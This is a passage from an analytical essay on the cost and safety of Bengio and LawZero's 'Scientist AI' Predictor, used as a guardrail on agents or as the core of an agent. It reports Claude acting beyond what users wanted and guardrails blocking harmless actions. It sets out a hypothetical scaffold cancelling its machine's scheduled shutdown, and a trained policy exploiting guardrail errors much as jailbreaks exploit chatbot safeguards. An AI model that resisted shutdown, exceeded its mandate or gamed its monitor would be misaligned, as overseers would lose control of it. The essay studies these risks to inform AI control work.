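New observations can be added to a query immediately, but they reach the weights only in a later training run. In theory this makes no difference, because the Bayesian posterior is the same whether a trial result is in the dataset or in the query. In practice, adding observations to the query works well for one new trial and badly for a new field with 100,000 papers, which would not fit. If each training run takes three months and the next begins as soon as the last one ends, the weights are always between three and six months out of date.

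The delay matters more when a system has to learn from its own attempts, as AlphaGo did. A scaffold could play Go by using the Predictor to estimate who is likely to win from each position, then add the finished games to the next dataset as facts. Each round would produce better games for the next. This appears to comply with the rules as written, but every round would need a separate training run, whereas ordinary self-play keeps improving the same network. The extra cost might be acceptable for a small network that plays only Go, but developers couldn't afford even ten rounds with a general model that costs billions of dollars to train, unless they could update it without starting again.

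Training in rounds also creates a slow feedback loop. People would use one Predictor's estimates to choose which experiments to run, and the results would train the next one. Bengio and colleagues point out that the current training run doesn't reward the Predictor for influencing future data, which removes the most direct incentive to do so. But their theorem covers only one run, so it doesn't bound the effects that could build up over several.

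### Forecasts that change the outcome

A passive system still affects the world when people act on its answers. Suppose a hospital wants to know how likely it is to run out of beds in January. With no forecast, the probability is 60%. Managers add more beds when the forecast is more alarming, so a forecast of q changes the probability to 0.6 − 0.5q.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the system such questions as if its output had no influence, for example because somebody deletes it immediately, or as if the system did not exist. The system would then answer 60%, but the managers would prepare in response, and the true probability would fall to 30%.

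Critics of the proposal object that this makes the system less accurate by design. People want forecasts so they can use them, but the system would describe a world in which they don't. In a world without the system, its chips, electricity and staff would go to other uses. This difference hardly matters for one hospital, but it could matter for economic forecasts if millions of people relied on the system. Bengio and colleagues note that if the imagined situation contradicts the training data, the probability is undefined and any answer would satisfy the training objective. The objection is strongest when the user wants to know what will happen. But a manager deciding whether to add beds needs to know the risk of doing nothing, and 60% is the right answer to that question.

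The 2026 design treats a released answer as an intervention and looks for a forecast that remains true after people hear it. Here the forecast q must satisfy q = 0.6 − 0.5q, so q = 0.4. If the managers hear 40%, the probability is 40%. This answers the objection about accuracy, but the hospital is more likely to run out of beds than if the managers had heard the exaggerated 60%. A system rewarded for good outcomes would therefore learn to exaggerate, which consequence invariance is supposed to prevent. The scaffold could avoid the problem by giving the managers a separate estimate for each number of extra beds.

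Finding a consistent forecast takes more computation. If the scaffold halves the range of possible values with each query, it needs seven queries to find q to within one percentage point, which use about 67,000 tokens in the slow mode. If there might be several consistent values, it has to search the whole range.

Sometimes no forecast matches the risk that results from releasing it. Suppose a city will close a bridge if the forecast risk of collapse reaches 50%. The risk is 80% if the bridge stays open and 10% if it closes. Any forecast below 50% is then too low, and any forecast of 50% or more is too high. For such cases, Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to release the value with the smallest discrepancy. Here that is a value just under 50%, which is about 30 points too low, while a forecast of 50% would be 40 points too high. The city would then leave the bridge open with an 80%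 risk of collapse. The guardrail might not block this forecast, because the risk would be just as high without it. Bengio and colleagues also permit selection rules based on predicted harm, and the designers would need one in this case.

The Predictor must also predict how people will react to its answers, but there are no records of this before its first deployment. Bengio and colleagues propose creating toy situations in which a prediction affects the result and adding them to the training data. Records of how people respond to opinion polls and weather warnings should also help. Most questions in the natural sciences don't have this problem, because predicting that a molecule will bind to a protein, for example, does not change whether it binds.

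### Which steps of a discovery need an agent?

A recent result in biology shows how the work might be divided. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes how agents running the company's model Claude searched DNA databases with only high-level direction from its scientists. They were looking for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents identified 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). One of the top candidates was a family of enzymes from very large viruses that infect bacteria. A series of DNA units, each about 200 letters long, sat next to the gene for the enzyme. Its function was still unknown when Anthropic announced the result.

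People chose the type of enzyme, and ordinary software can collect and sort known kinds of sequence. The difficult step was noticing the repeats. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that standard software sorts sequences by features researchers choose in advance, so it misses any other anomaly. According to the records of the agents' work, Claude read the DNA directly and recognized the unusual pattern.

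A good predictor should be able to recognize a repeat, because after reading one unit it can anticipate much of the next. A scaffold could have queried a Predictor about whether each of the 3,500 candidates contained anything that known systems lack. At 10,000 tokens per candidate, this would have cost about US$350 at the same illustrative price. But the search covered 1.9 billion protein clusters, and querying the Predictor about all of them would have cost US$19 million even at 1,000 tokens each. Code would have to filter them first, using features chosen in advance. An agent can change its filter when it finds something odd. A scaffold might do the same by having the Explainer propose the next analysis, but nobody appears to have demonstrated this.

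The account of how much the agents did alone comes from Anthropic. Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the discovery was controversial. If people guided the search more closely than Anthropic described, the case is weaker evidence that such a discovery needs an autonomous agent.

Prediction and agency are easier to separate in protein design. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* explains that specialized models already design proteins and rank them by how likely they are to bind to a target, but experts usually spend days or weeks coordinating the process. Adaptyv Bio, which tested Claude's designs, describes a system in which a general model plans the work, specialized models make the predictions and designs, and an automated laboratory measures the results. A Predictor could help rank the designs, but something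 else would have to generate them and coordinate the work.

Claude's designs succeeded against 14 of 15 targets, and 22% to 35% of the designs bound, compared with a typical rate of 10% to 15%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. The difference is only a rough guide to what an agent adds, because the typical rate does not come from the same experiment run without an agent. If a scaffold without an agent achieved a rate of 12% instead of 30%, a laboratory would need to test 50 designs instead of 20 to find six that bind.

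A project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks comes closer to the research cycle that Bengio and colleagues propose. Scientific American reported that people set the objective, OpenAI's GPT-5 designed the experiments and Ginkgo's automated laboratory ran them. The researchers chose a green-glowing jellyfish protein because it gives a fast, unambiguous signal. With such a signal, a Predictor could forecast the result of each possible experiment, and a short program could choose the next batch. The search for new enzymes had no such signal because nobody knew in advance what to measure.

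## What does it cost to use one as a guardrail on other agents?

LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. The guardrail doesn't change the agent, so the agent keeps everything it learned through reinforcement learning. But checking the agent's actions takes computation and time, and the guardrail sometimes blocks a harmless action.

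Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Suppose the designers have named the outage of an essential service as the harm. The scaffold holds the patch back and makes the same comparison as for the valerian answer, here between the risk of an outage if the agent installs the patch and the risk if it doesn't. If the Predictor's estimates are 3% and 1%, the added risk is

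logit 0.03 − logit 0.01 = −3.48 + 4.60 = 1.12.

With a threshold of 0.5, the scaffold blocks the patch. If the first estimate were 1.2%, the added risk would be 0.18 and the installation would go ahead.

Lu and Bengio suggest that the scaffold could also respond in milder ways, by asking for more tests, a revised plan or a person's approval, or by switching to a safer fallback. An agent needs a fallback because doing nothing is not always safe. Stopping halfway through moving a database, for example, may leave it unusable. In their 2026 paper on the Predictor, Bengio and colleagues say that a guardrail on actions needs a conservative default action for such cases, but they leave its design open. Developers would probably have to work out a default for each kind of task.

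### Paying for a second model

When 80,000 Hours interviewed Bengio in April 2026, Rob Wiblin estimated that a guardrail would double the cost of computation, because a company would have to build a second model as capable as the first. Bengio said this was "roughly right". The estimate mainly concerns building the models, and companies could share that expense. If five companies split the cost of training one frontier-sized guardrail, each would pay for a fifth of a training run.

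Bengio's smaller, specialized guardrail would cost less, but he warns in the same interview that a monitor less capable than the agent may fail to stop it. To judge a programming agent, a guardrail has to understand what the programs will do, so it needs much of the agent's knowledge. The saving is therefore likely to be largest for agents with narrow jobs. Wiblin argued, and Bengio agreed, that even a less intelligent guardrail would be useful as an independent judge because it would be built so differently from the agent.

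The running cost depends mostly on whether the Predictor answers in its fast or slow mode. If an agent uses 2,000 tokens per action and each slow estimate takes an illustrative 9,600, the two estimates take 19,200 tokens, or 9.6 times as many as the action. In a task of 200 actions, the agent would use 400,000 tokens and the guardrail would use 3.84 million. At US$10 per million tokens, the guardrail would raise the cost of the task from US$4 to US$42.40.

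In the fast mode the Predictor writes almost nothing, so most of the computation goes into reading. Iulian Serban, who directs research and development at LawZero, says the system will analyse the "actions, responses and history" of the AI it guards. The scaffold can save the intermediate results from reading the history and reuse them for both questions. If the Predictor is as large as the agent and reads all 2,000 new tokens, it performs about as many operations as the agent did to write them, though chips run much more efficiently when a model reads text than when it writes it. If the Predictor reads only a 200-token command, the check adds about 10% to the agent's operations. A Predictor a tenth of the size would add about 1%.

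These figures are for one harm. If the designers name 20, the scaffold can join them with "or" and still need only two estimates, but then it can't apply a stricter threshold to the worst harms. Handling each harm separately takes 40 estimates, or 384,000 tokens per action in the slow mode.

As with ordinary questions, a scaffold could save the slow mode for doubtful cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar arrangement in its programming agent, Claude Code. A classifier checks actions in two stages. It first gives a one-token verdict on whether to allow or block each action, then reasons in writing about only the ones it flagged. In a test on 10,000 real actions, the first stage flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones. If the Predictor's fast mode sent the same share of actions to the slow mode, the slow estimates would use an average of 1,632 tokens for every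 action checked, or 82% of what the agent itself uses.

Claude Code also skips the check for actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and for edits inside the user's project, which are easy to review and undo. If two thirds of an agent's actions skipped the check, the average would fall to 544 tokens per action, or 27% of what the agent itself uses.

### Waiting for the verdict

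The agent has to wait for each check. If all the chains of reasoning for both slow estimates run at once, they take about three seconds at 100 tokens a second. The agent takes 20 seconds to write a 2,000-token action at that speed, so the check makes the agent 15% slower and adds ten minutes to a task of 200 actions. If the chains ran one after another, the checks for that task would take more than ten hours.

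Checks by a small model hardly delay an agent. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, measured how long small models take to write a 14-token verdict on an NVIDIA B300 chip. A model with 1.7 billion weights took 27 milliseconds and one with 4 billion took 39, not counting the time to read the input. At 39 milliseconds each, 200 verdicts take less than eight seconds. A Predictor as large as a frontier model would be slower. Manohararajah and Thangarasa, who present these times as a problem, work for a company designing a faster chip for such checks. The delay matters more for a chatbot, whose user watches the reply appear, than for an agent that spends 20 seconds on each action.

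Developers can avoid the wait by letting the action go ahead and checking it afterwards. OpenAI sometimes runs its safety model this way, according to Manohararajah and Thangarasa. This would work for an edit that the agent can undo but not for a payment.

### When the guardrail blocks a harmless action

Even a small error rate causes frequent interruptions in long tasks. If a guardrail blocks 0.1% of harmless actions, and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one wrongful block in 200 actions is

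1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ = 18%.

Claude Code's check blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in Anthropic's test when both stages were used. At that rate, the chance of at least one wrongful block in 200 harmless actions would be about 55%.

An interruption can add little work. When Claude Code blocks an action, it tells the agent why, and the agent usually finds another way. If 0.4% of checked actions are wrongly blocked, a task with 200 of them has 0.8 wrongful blocks on average. If each block leads to one 2,000-token retry, the task uses only 0.4% more tokens. But if the agent stops at midnight and waits for somebody to arrive in the morning, the task is delayed by hours.

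The guardrail's errors are also unlikely to be independent. If a user really does want to delete 500 customer accounts and the guardrail wrongly blocks the first deletion, it will probably block the next two. Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include at least one block, but that figure doesn't separate wrongful blocks from correct ones.

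Reducing wrongful blocks usually means missing more dangerous actions. Anthropic also tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Adding the second stage to the first reduced wrongful blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the share of these actions it missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

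In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. A Predictor would face the same difficulty, because it would also have to infer from a few messages whether the user agreed, which is a latent variable. LawZero's training method is meant to improve such inferences, but nobody has published a test of it on this problem.

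Because dangerous actions are rare, even a fairly accurate guardrail could block more harmless actions than dangerous ones. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a guardrail with Claude Code's error rates would block about 50 harmless actions for every dangerous one.

Still, the usual alternative is to ask the user to approve each action, and people are not very good at catching dangerous ones. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do programming tasks and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already seen 50 or more requests rejected it only about 5% of the time. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but real users also approve 97% of requests.

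A guardrail may save time compared with manual approval. Anthropic's business customers who use the automatic check submit about 25% more finished code changes, though the teams that chose to use it may have been more productive anyway.

### Why a Scientist AI might block more

The use of log-odds is one of two features of the Scientist AI design that could produce additional wrongful blocks. When probabilities are small, a threshold of 0.5 lets an action increase the risk by up to about 65% of its starting value, however low that value is. The scaffold therefore blocks an action that raises the risk of an outage from one in a billion to two in a billion, because this adds 0.69 to the log-odds. It allows an action that raises the risk from 10% to 14%, which adds only 0.38.

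The 2026 paper includes a partial remedy, which is to raise any probability below a set floor to that floor before calculating the log-odds. With a floor of one in 100,000, the two tiny risks would count as equal and the action would pass. Bengio and colleagues introduce the floor to avoid infinite values and do not suggest how high it should be. A floor that is too high hides risks that build up over many actions. For example, a million actions, each with a risk just below one in 100,000, could cause almost ten outages.

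Bengio told 80,000 Hours that when a statement about harm has several interpretations, the Predictor will be less certain and the system will probably reject the request. He also wants the Predictor to estimate how reliable its own answers are, so that the system can reject questions the Predictor can't answer well.

For example, suppose a user tells an agent to "remove the old accounts". The Predictor gives a 90% probability that this means accounts that customers have closed, in which case the risk of serious harm is 0.1%. There is a 10% probability that it means customers who haven't logged in recently, and then the risk is 20%. The average is

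0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 2.1%.

If the risk without the deletion is 0.1%, the added risk is about 3.1 percentage points, far above the threshold. The scaffold could ask the user instead of blocking the deletion. If the user said they meant the closed accounts, the estimate would drop to 0.1% and the agent could continue. Answering one question takes little time, but an agent that keeps asking questions loses much of its advantage over a tool that needs supervision.

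### How much reward does caution cost?

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies the trade-off between caution and reward in a simple simulation. Its guardrail assigns a probability to each of many theories of how the world works, based on the evidence so far. The paper proposes using the highest estimate of harm from any theory that is still plausible. The simplest estimate, an average over the theories, could be much too low if the guardrail gives the true theory a low probability.

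Suppose there are three theories about an action:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Probability of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| B | 0.08 | 4% |
| C | 0.02 | 50% |

The average risk is 1.4%. To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail ranks them from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The ratio of these two probabilities is 0.08/0.98 = 0.082 for B and 0.02 for C. With α = 0.05, the guardrail keeps A and B and estimates the risk at 4%. With α = 0.01, it also keeps C and the estimate rises to 50%. If the limit is 2%, the guardrail would allow the action using the average but block it using either cautious estimate.

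In return, the cautious method comes with a guarantee. Suppose the true theory had probability p before any evidence arrived. If α is less than δ × p, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the true risk, however long it runs. This holds even if the agent's choices affect which evidence arrives.

In the simulation, an agent chooses among ten slot machines for up to 25 turns. Each machine has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features pay. A machine's payout is the number of paying features it has, plus random noise. If the payout exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the game ends. The machines that pay most are therefore the most likely to explode, as in a business whose profits conflict with safety. The guardrail removes any machine whose estimated risk of exploding is above a threshold, and if it removes all ten, the game ends.

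Bengio and colleagues averaged the results over 10,000 games. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare and reward was low. As α approached 1, it rejected very little and explosions became frequent. Reward rose at first as the guardrail became less cautious, but when the risk limit was also loose, so many games ended early that reward began to fall. At intermediate values of α, the cautious method performed about as well as the simple average, and sometimes worse on both safety and reward.

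The guarantee requires a cautious setting of α. The hidden list has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible versions, all equally probable at the start, so 95% confidence requires an α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. At that level, the guardrail keeps nearly every theory that the evidence hasn't practically ruled out. The guarantee doesn't hold at larger values of α, where the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that really had a 50% chance of causing an explosion and often overestimated the risk of safer ones.

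For comparison, the researchers tested a guardrail that knew the true theory. It almost eliminated explosions when the limit was strict, but explosions were common when it allowed a 10% risk per action. If every action carried that risk, 93% of 25-turn games would end in an explosion. So in a long task, a guardrail needs a strict limit even if its estimates are perfect. To keep the total risk below 1% over 200 actions, the limit would have to be about 0.005% per action. Estimating probabilities that small by sampling takes a lot of compute.

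The simulation probably exaggerates the trade-off for ordinary work, because most useful actions do not become more dangerous as they become more useful. It also makes the guardrail's task too easy, because a computer can check all 1,024 theories exactly, whereas a real guardrail would have to search for the most cautious plausible theory at every check. Bengio and colleagues say this search is much harder than approximating the posterior alone, and suggest training a network to do it. They also list excessive caution as an open problem, because some simple theories may predict harm from harmless actions no matter how much data arrives. One possible remedy is a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour to the agent.

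The 2026 design uses the Predictor's average over theories and adds a safety margin. It avoids the search and should block less, but it gives up the guarantee about the true risk.

That guarantee also holds only if the true theory is among those the guardrail considers. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique posted to the forum LessWrong, argues that this assumption is circular, because to verify it developers would need to know that the system's account of the world is adequate, which is much of what they wanted the guarantee to establish. LessWrong's automated moderation rejected the post under a rule against AI-written work, but the 2024 paper states the assumption openly.

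The critique also says the guarantee has no fallback if the assumption fails, but the paper does offer a partial one. If the data points are independent and come from an unchanging source, belief settles on the theories closest to the truth overall. But a theory can predict almost everything well and still be wrong about a rare harm. Developers could include more theories to increase the chance that one is true, but each would then start with a lower probability. The guarantee would then need a smaller α, which would make the guardrail block more harmless actions.

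### What current safety classifiers cost

AI companies already screen conversations with classifiers, and some have published the costs. Anthropic's classifiers look for help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that the version Anthropic described in 2025 added 23% to computation and refused 0.38% of real traffic. They compared a later system of the same type with three newer designs:

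| Design | Computation, relative to the first row | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one for whatever it flags | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier for whatever it flags | 3.5% | 0.050% |

If the guardrail in the first row still uses about 23% as much computation as the main model, the one in the last row uses 0.8%. Manohararajah and Thangarasa report that Anthropic's estimate is about 1%.

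Most of the final saving comes from the probe, a simple formula that estimates harm from the guarded model's internal activity. Because the probe reuses computation the model has already done, it needs only about 377,000 operations per token in an example from Cunningham and colleagues, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion weights. The probe sent only 5.5% of traffic on to the classifier. Google DeepMind uses a similar arrangement that passes about 8% of traffic to a full language model. The combination outperforms the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

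These figures are probably too favourable as a forecast for Scientist AI. The Anthropic classifiers screen conversations for one kind of harm, while a guardrail on agents has to assess actions as varied as deleting a file and making a bank transfer. Claude Code's check covers a wider range of harms and wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions, eight times the refusal rate of the newest weapons classifier, though the two percentages come from different kinds of traffic. OpenAI's monitoring of its GPT-6 Astra model is closer to what LawZero proposes, because it checks for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools. OpenAI says this takes significant compute but gives no figure.

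A Scientist AI guardrail also can't get its estimates from the agent's internal activity, because it is a separate network. The agent's developer could still screen actions with a probe of that activity and send only the suspicious ones to the Predictor. If the probe flagged 5.5% of all actions, the slow mode would average 1,056 tokens per action, about half of what the agent uses. But the Predictor would never see the dangerous actions that the probe missed, so its honesty would help only with the flagged ones.

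## Can an agent be built from the Predictor, and at what price?

A guardrail has to be about as intelligent as the agent it checks. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) bases an objection to Scientist AI on this point. If a company has a trustworthy system that is as capable as its untrusted agent and costs about as much to run, it is unclear why the company would use the untrusted agent. Bengio's long-term plan would replace that agent with one built from the Predictor. But the Predictor only evaluates actions, so an agent built this way has to query it a great many times.

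### Choosing actions by asking questions

In the basic construction Bengio described to 80,000 Hours, a scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability that each action under consideration will achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal.

For example, a company wants to move its customer database to a new server by Monday. The designers have named the permanent loss of customer records as the harm and set a limit of 1% on its probability. The Predictor gives these estimates:

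| Action | Database moved by Monday | Records lost |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the records, check the copy, then switch servers | 80% | 0.1% |
| Copy the records and switch without checking | 95% | 3% |
| Wait for the supplier's engineers | 30% | 0.05% |

The scaffold discards the unchecked copy because 3% is over the limit. The checked copy is the most likely of the remaining actions to succeed, so the scaffold starts it, adds the result to its notes and queries the Predictor about the next step.

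The table needs two columns because, with a single number, a higher chance of success can make up for a 3% risk of disaster. Bengio's wording puts both goals into one question, and a scaffold that maximized only that probability would choose the unchecked copy. Its chance of moving the database without losing any records is at least 95 − 3 = 92%, while the checked copy's is at most 80%.

The estimates also depend on who does the rest of the job. If the Predictor was trained on records of ordinary administrators, it may estimate how often they finish on time after such a start, and that estimate will be wrong for an agent that works better or worse than they do. The scaffold could instead query the Predictor about the scaffold's own future behaviour, but that behaviour depends on answers the Predictor has not yet given.

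The agent also needs a component that writes the list of actions. Fornasiere and colleagues describe a generator for this, roughly the Explainer of the later paper, and do not hold it to the same safety standard as the part that estimates probabilities. The generator may even produce misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as a neutral estimator judges them. The researchers compare this to proof systems in which a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the claims of a powerful, untrusted prover. The comparison is a little generous to the Predictor, because mathematicians can calculate how often such a verifier will accept a false claim, but nobody knows how often a Predictor would approve a bad action.

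### The bill for a 50-step task

If the scaffold uses two questions for each of 20 candidate actions, it needs 40 questions per step, or 2,000 in a 50-step task. In the slow mode, at the illustrative 9,600 tokens per question, the task takes 19.2 million tokens. An ordinary agent that uses 2,000 tokens per step would need 100,000. At US$10 per million tokens, the task costs US$192 instead of US$1.

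Writing the candidates adds 200,000 tokens if each one is a 200-token command. If the generator also reasons for 2,000 tokens about each, the reasoning adds another 2 million.

The delay could grow much less than the amount of computation, because the 40 questions in a step are independent. A developer with enough chips could run all 1,280 chains of reasoning at once, adding about three seconds per step and two and a half minutes to the whole task.

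Even with this much compute, the search is shallow, because the scaffold evaluates one action at a time and relies on the Predictor to forecast what follows. Comparing explicit sequences of three actions, with 20 options at each point, would require judging 8,000 sequences and take about 154 million tokens for a single step.

No developer would run an agent this way for ordinary work. The table shows some cheaper methods, leaving out the cost of writing the candidates and of the fast questions, which is mostly for reading:

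| How the scaffold chooses an action | Slow questions per task | Tokens for slow questions | Relative to the ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 20 candidates slowly | 2,000 | 19.2 million | 192 times |
| Judge 5 candidates slowly | 500 | 4.8 million | 48 times |
| Judge 20 candidates fast, then recheck the best one slowly | 100 | 960,000 | 9.6 times |
| Take one action from a trained policy and check its harm slowly | 50 | 480,000 | 4.8 times |

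A trained policy is a model that maps a situation directly to an action. If the Predictor also checked the policy's actions in its fast mode, the agent might need little more compute to run than an ordinary one.

Each of these savings has a drawback. A shorter list of candidates is more likely to contain none that is both safe and effective. If one candidate in ten is both, a list of 20 has none 12% of the time, while a list of five has none 59% of the time. When that happens, the scaffold must request more candidates, get help from a person or use a worse option.

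When the scaffold chooses the action with the highest fast estimate, it tends to choose one whose estimate is much too high. If all 20 candidates have a 50% chance of success, and the fast estimates vary around this figure with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the highest estimate will be about 69% on average. The scaffold then picks an action that is no better than the rest and overestimates the task's chance of success.

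The same effect is more serious for harm. The only dangerous candidates that stay on the list are those the Predictor failed to recognize as dangerous. If it misses 1% of dangerous actions, and its errors are independent, it will approve at least one of 20 dangerous candidates 18% of the time. With 300 dangerous candidates, this rises to 95%. A wider search can therefore find better actions, but it can also find more of the guardrail's mistakes. Rechecking in the slow mode helps only if that mode doesn't make the same mistakes.

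### One network for the policy and the guardrail

The trained policy offers the largest saving, and Bengio's plan for an agent focuses on training that policy safely. He told 80,000 Hours that the same neural network would serve as both policy and guardrail, estimating the probability of actions in the first role and the probability of harm in the second.

One way to read this is that the scaffold turns its question round. Instead of asking how likely success is after a certain action, it asks how likely each action is, given that the task ended well. By Bayes' rule,

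P(action | success without harm) ∝ P(action) × P(success without harm | action),

where P(action) is how often the agents in the training records take that action in such a situation. This would suit the Predictor, because it is only another conditional probability to learn from recorded trajectories.

However, the policy favours common actions over good ones. If administrators use a clumsy method 90% of the time and it works 30% of the time, its weight is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. If 1% of them use a clever method that works 90% of the time, its weight is 0.009. The policy would choose the clumsy method 30 times as often.

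To get a better policy, developers could run the full search on a million practice situations and train the network to output the chosen action directly. At 384,000 tokens per situation, this would cost about US$3.8 million, which they would recover after about 20,000 tasks by not running the full search each time.

Bengio thinks training for success also creates the danger. A policy trained separately by reinforcement learning might learn to anticipate the guardrail, especially if its training data included past refusals. It could then find proposals that the guardrail wrongly approves, much as people find prompts that get past a chatbot's safeguards. Bengio calls the completely adversarial case "hopeless", because every neural network makes some errors that a strong enough opponent can find.

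Bengio proposes training both parts together, so that developers control what the policy learns. Training would use the network's estimates of its own reliability to avoid optimizing the policy where the guardrail is uncertain. He has not published the procedure, but it might work as follows. Suppose the Predictor estimates the risk of deleting some old log files at 0.8%, with an interval from 0.6% to 0.9%, and the risk of running an unfamiliar repair tool at 0.3%, with an interval from 0% to 6%. Although the repair tool has the lower estimate, the system would use the upper bound of 6% and reject it under the 1% limit. If the policy got no credit in training for rejected actions, training would not push it towards cases where the guardrail is uncertain.

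This works only if the intervals are wide where the errors are large. A network can give a narrow interval around a wrong estimate, and a policy could still learn to exploit such errors. Bengio says that the uncertainty estimates improve the chances of safety but that his mathematical guarantee does not formally need them.

Sharing a network avoids the need for a second model but makes the guardrail less independent. If the network wrongly assigns a high probability to the old server having a backup, the policy may propose wiping the server and the guardrail may approve it for the same reason. If the policy proposes something dangerous once in 100 actions, a guardrail that misses 5% of these proposals lets through one dangerous action in 2,000. If shared errors raise the miss rate to 50%, it lets through one in 200.

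The agent would also need compute and a network on the scale of the best models of the time, which LawZero cannot afford by itself. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that this version "might take more years than months".

### Does the safety argument carry over?

The 2026 theorem covers a Predictor behind its guardrail, and Bengio and colleagues leave safety cases for agents built on the Predictor to future work. Bengio said in April that he could reuse the same mathematics for an agent. The guarantee would again be that the system has an exponentially small probability of achieving a "challenging and harmful" goal, meaning one that a randomly initialized network could achieve only by extraordinary luck. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no paper on the agentic version, so outsiders cannot yet check the argument.

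To cover an agent, the published proof would need a new reason to expect a small C, the factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous networks. For the Predictor, the reason is that no training signal depends on the effects of its answers. A policy trained to choose successful actions does receive such a signal, even if the success is only predicted. Fornasiere and colleagues write that consequence invariance rules out objectives that optimize for anticipated future performance, "as in model-based planning". But Bengio describes the agent's training as closer to model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system uses a learned model of the world to work out a policy. He also says he would train the agent "in a modified way", so he may have a different rule in mind, but he has not published one.

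The guarantee could be useless if C is large. If one network in a trillion is dangerous at the start and training multiplies that share by 1,000, the bound is one in a billion. If training for success often rewards shortcuts that lead to harm, the factor might be ten billion, and the bound would be 1%. These numbers are invented, but nobody has published better ones. Bengio answers that the guardrail takes part in the training. Causing serious harm would require large deviations from the Bayesian answer, and the training objective penalizes them. He adds that the proof relies on certain properties of the training, such as random noise in the updates.

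Long tasks are another difficulty, because the guardrail checks one action at a time. Suppose it allows any action that adds less than 0.5 to the log-odds of harm, measured from the risk after the previous action. If the risk starts at 0.1%, 14 actions just under the threshold can raise it to about 50%.

Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk budget among the actions. If 50 actions share a budget of 0.5 equally, each gets 0.01, which would let it raise a risk of 0.100% only to 0.101%. Detecting such a small difference would require the Predictor's estimates to have a relative error below 1%. If the Predictor estimates risk by sampling, that takes at least 900 times as many samples as an error of 30%. Using the same imagined futures for both estimates would cancel much of the error, but a strict budget would still make the slow mode need more computation or block more harmless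 actions.

An agent also depends more on how well harm is defined. Bengio and colleagues write that defining harm well enough to withstand optimization would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They say their theorem does not need a perfect definition, because the definition affects only the guardrail and their analysis of the system. But an agent that searches for successful actions subjects the definition to this kind of optimization. If the designers have defined harm only as the loss of customer records, the search may find a quick method that keeps every record but exposes them all to the public.

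The scaffold could choose a dangerous action even if every estimate were correct. Suppose the database move takes all weekend, and the company shuts down the agent's machine every Saturday night. The Predictor estimates a 60% chance of success if the agent leaves the schedule alone and 90% if it cancels the shutdown. Nobody has trained the network to preserve itself, and both numbers may be accurate. The scaffold will still cancel the shutdown unless the harm question rules this out. Bengio and colleagues give escape from human oversight as an example of a harm that designers could name. But the protection then depends on the designers having named the right harm, whereas a Predictor that only answers questions is supposed to be safe because it has no goals.

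### If anyone can turn an oracle into an agent

An old objection to oracles, systems that only answer questions, is that they are too easily made into agents. The objection applies even to simple programs. A program that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player when someone plays the moves it rates highest. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) goes further and counts an oracle that interacts with a persistent world as already an agent. Its actions are the text it produces, though it has less control over events and fewer ways to act than an ordinary agent.

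Since Bengio now plans to make this conversion himself, his reply is that the safety of the original model can survive it.

Reinforcement learning selects an ordinary agent's outputs for their results, so a hidden goal can influence all of them. An agent built from a Predictor and a scaffold instead has its goal written in the question, where people can read it. The Predictor's estimates are not supposed to depend on how the scaffold will use them. If an operator stops the program, the network has no training that would lead it to resist.

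This defence is strongest when ordinary code chooses the action, which costs US$192 per task in the example. It is weaker for a trained policy, which is cheaper, because training has selected the network's outputs for their predicted results. The case for the trained policy therefore depends most on the unpublished proof.

The reply also doesn't help against people who want a dangerous agent. Leaving out the harm questions would halve the number of tokens needed for the full search, from 19.2 million to 9.6 million. Bengio concedes that somebody could remove the guardrail or tell the system to fend for itself. He says this is why technical safety is not sufficient, and he wants international agreements on managing misuse and the power that AI brings.

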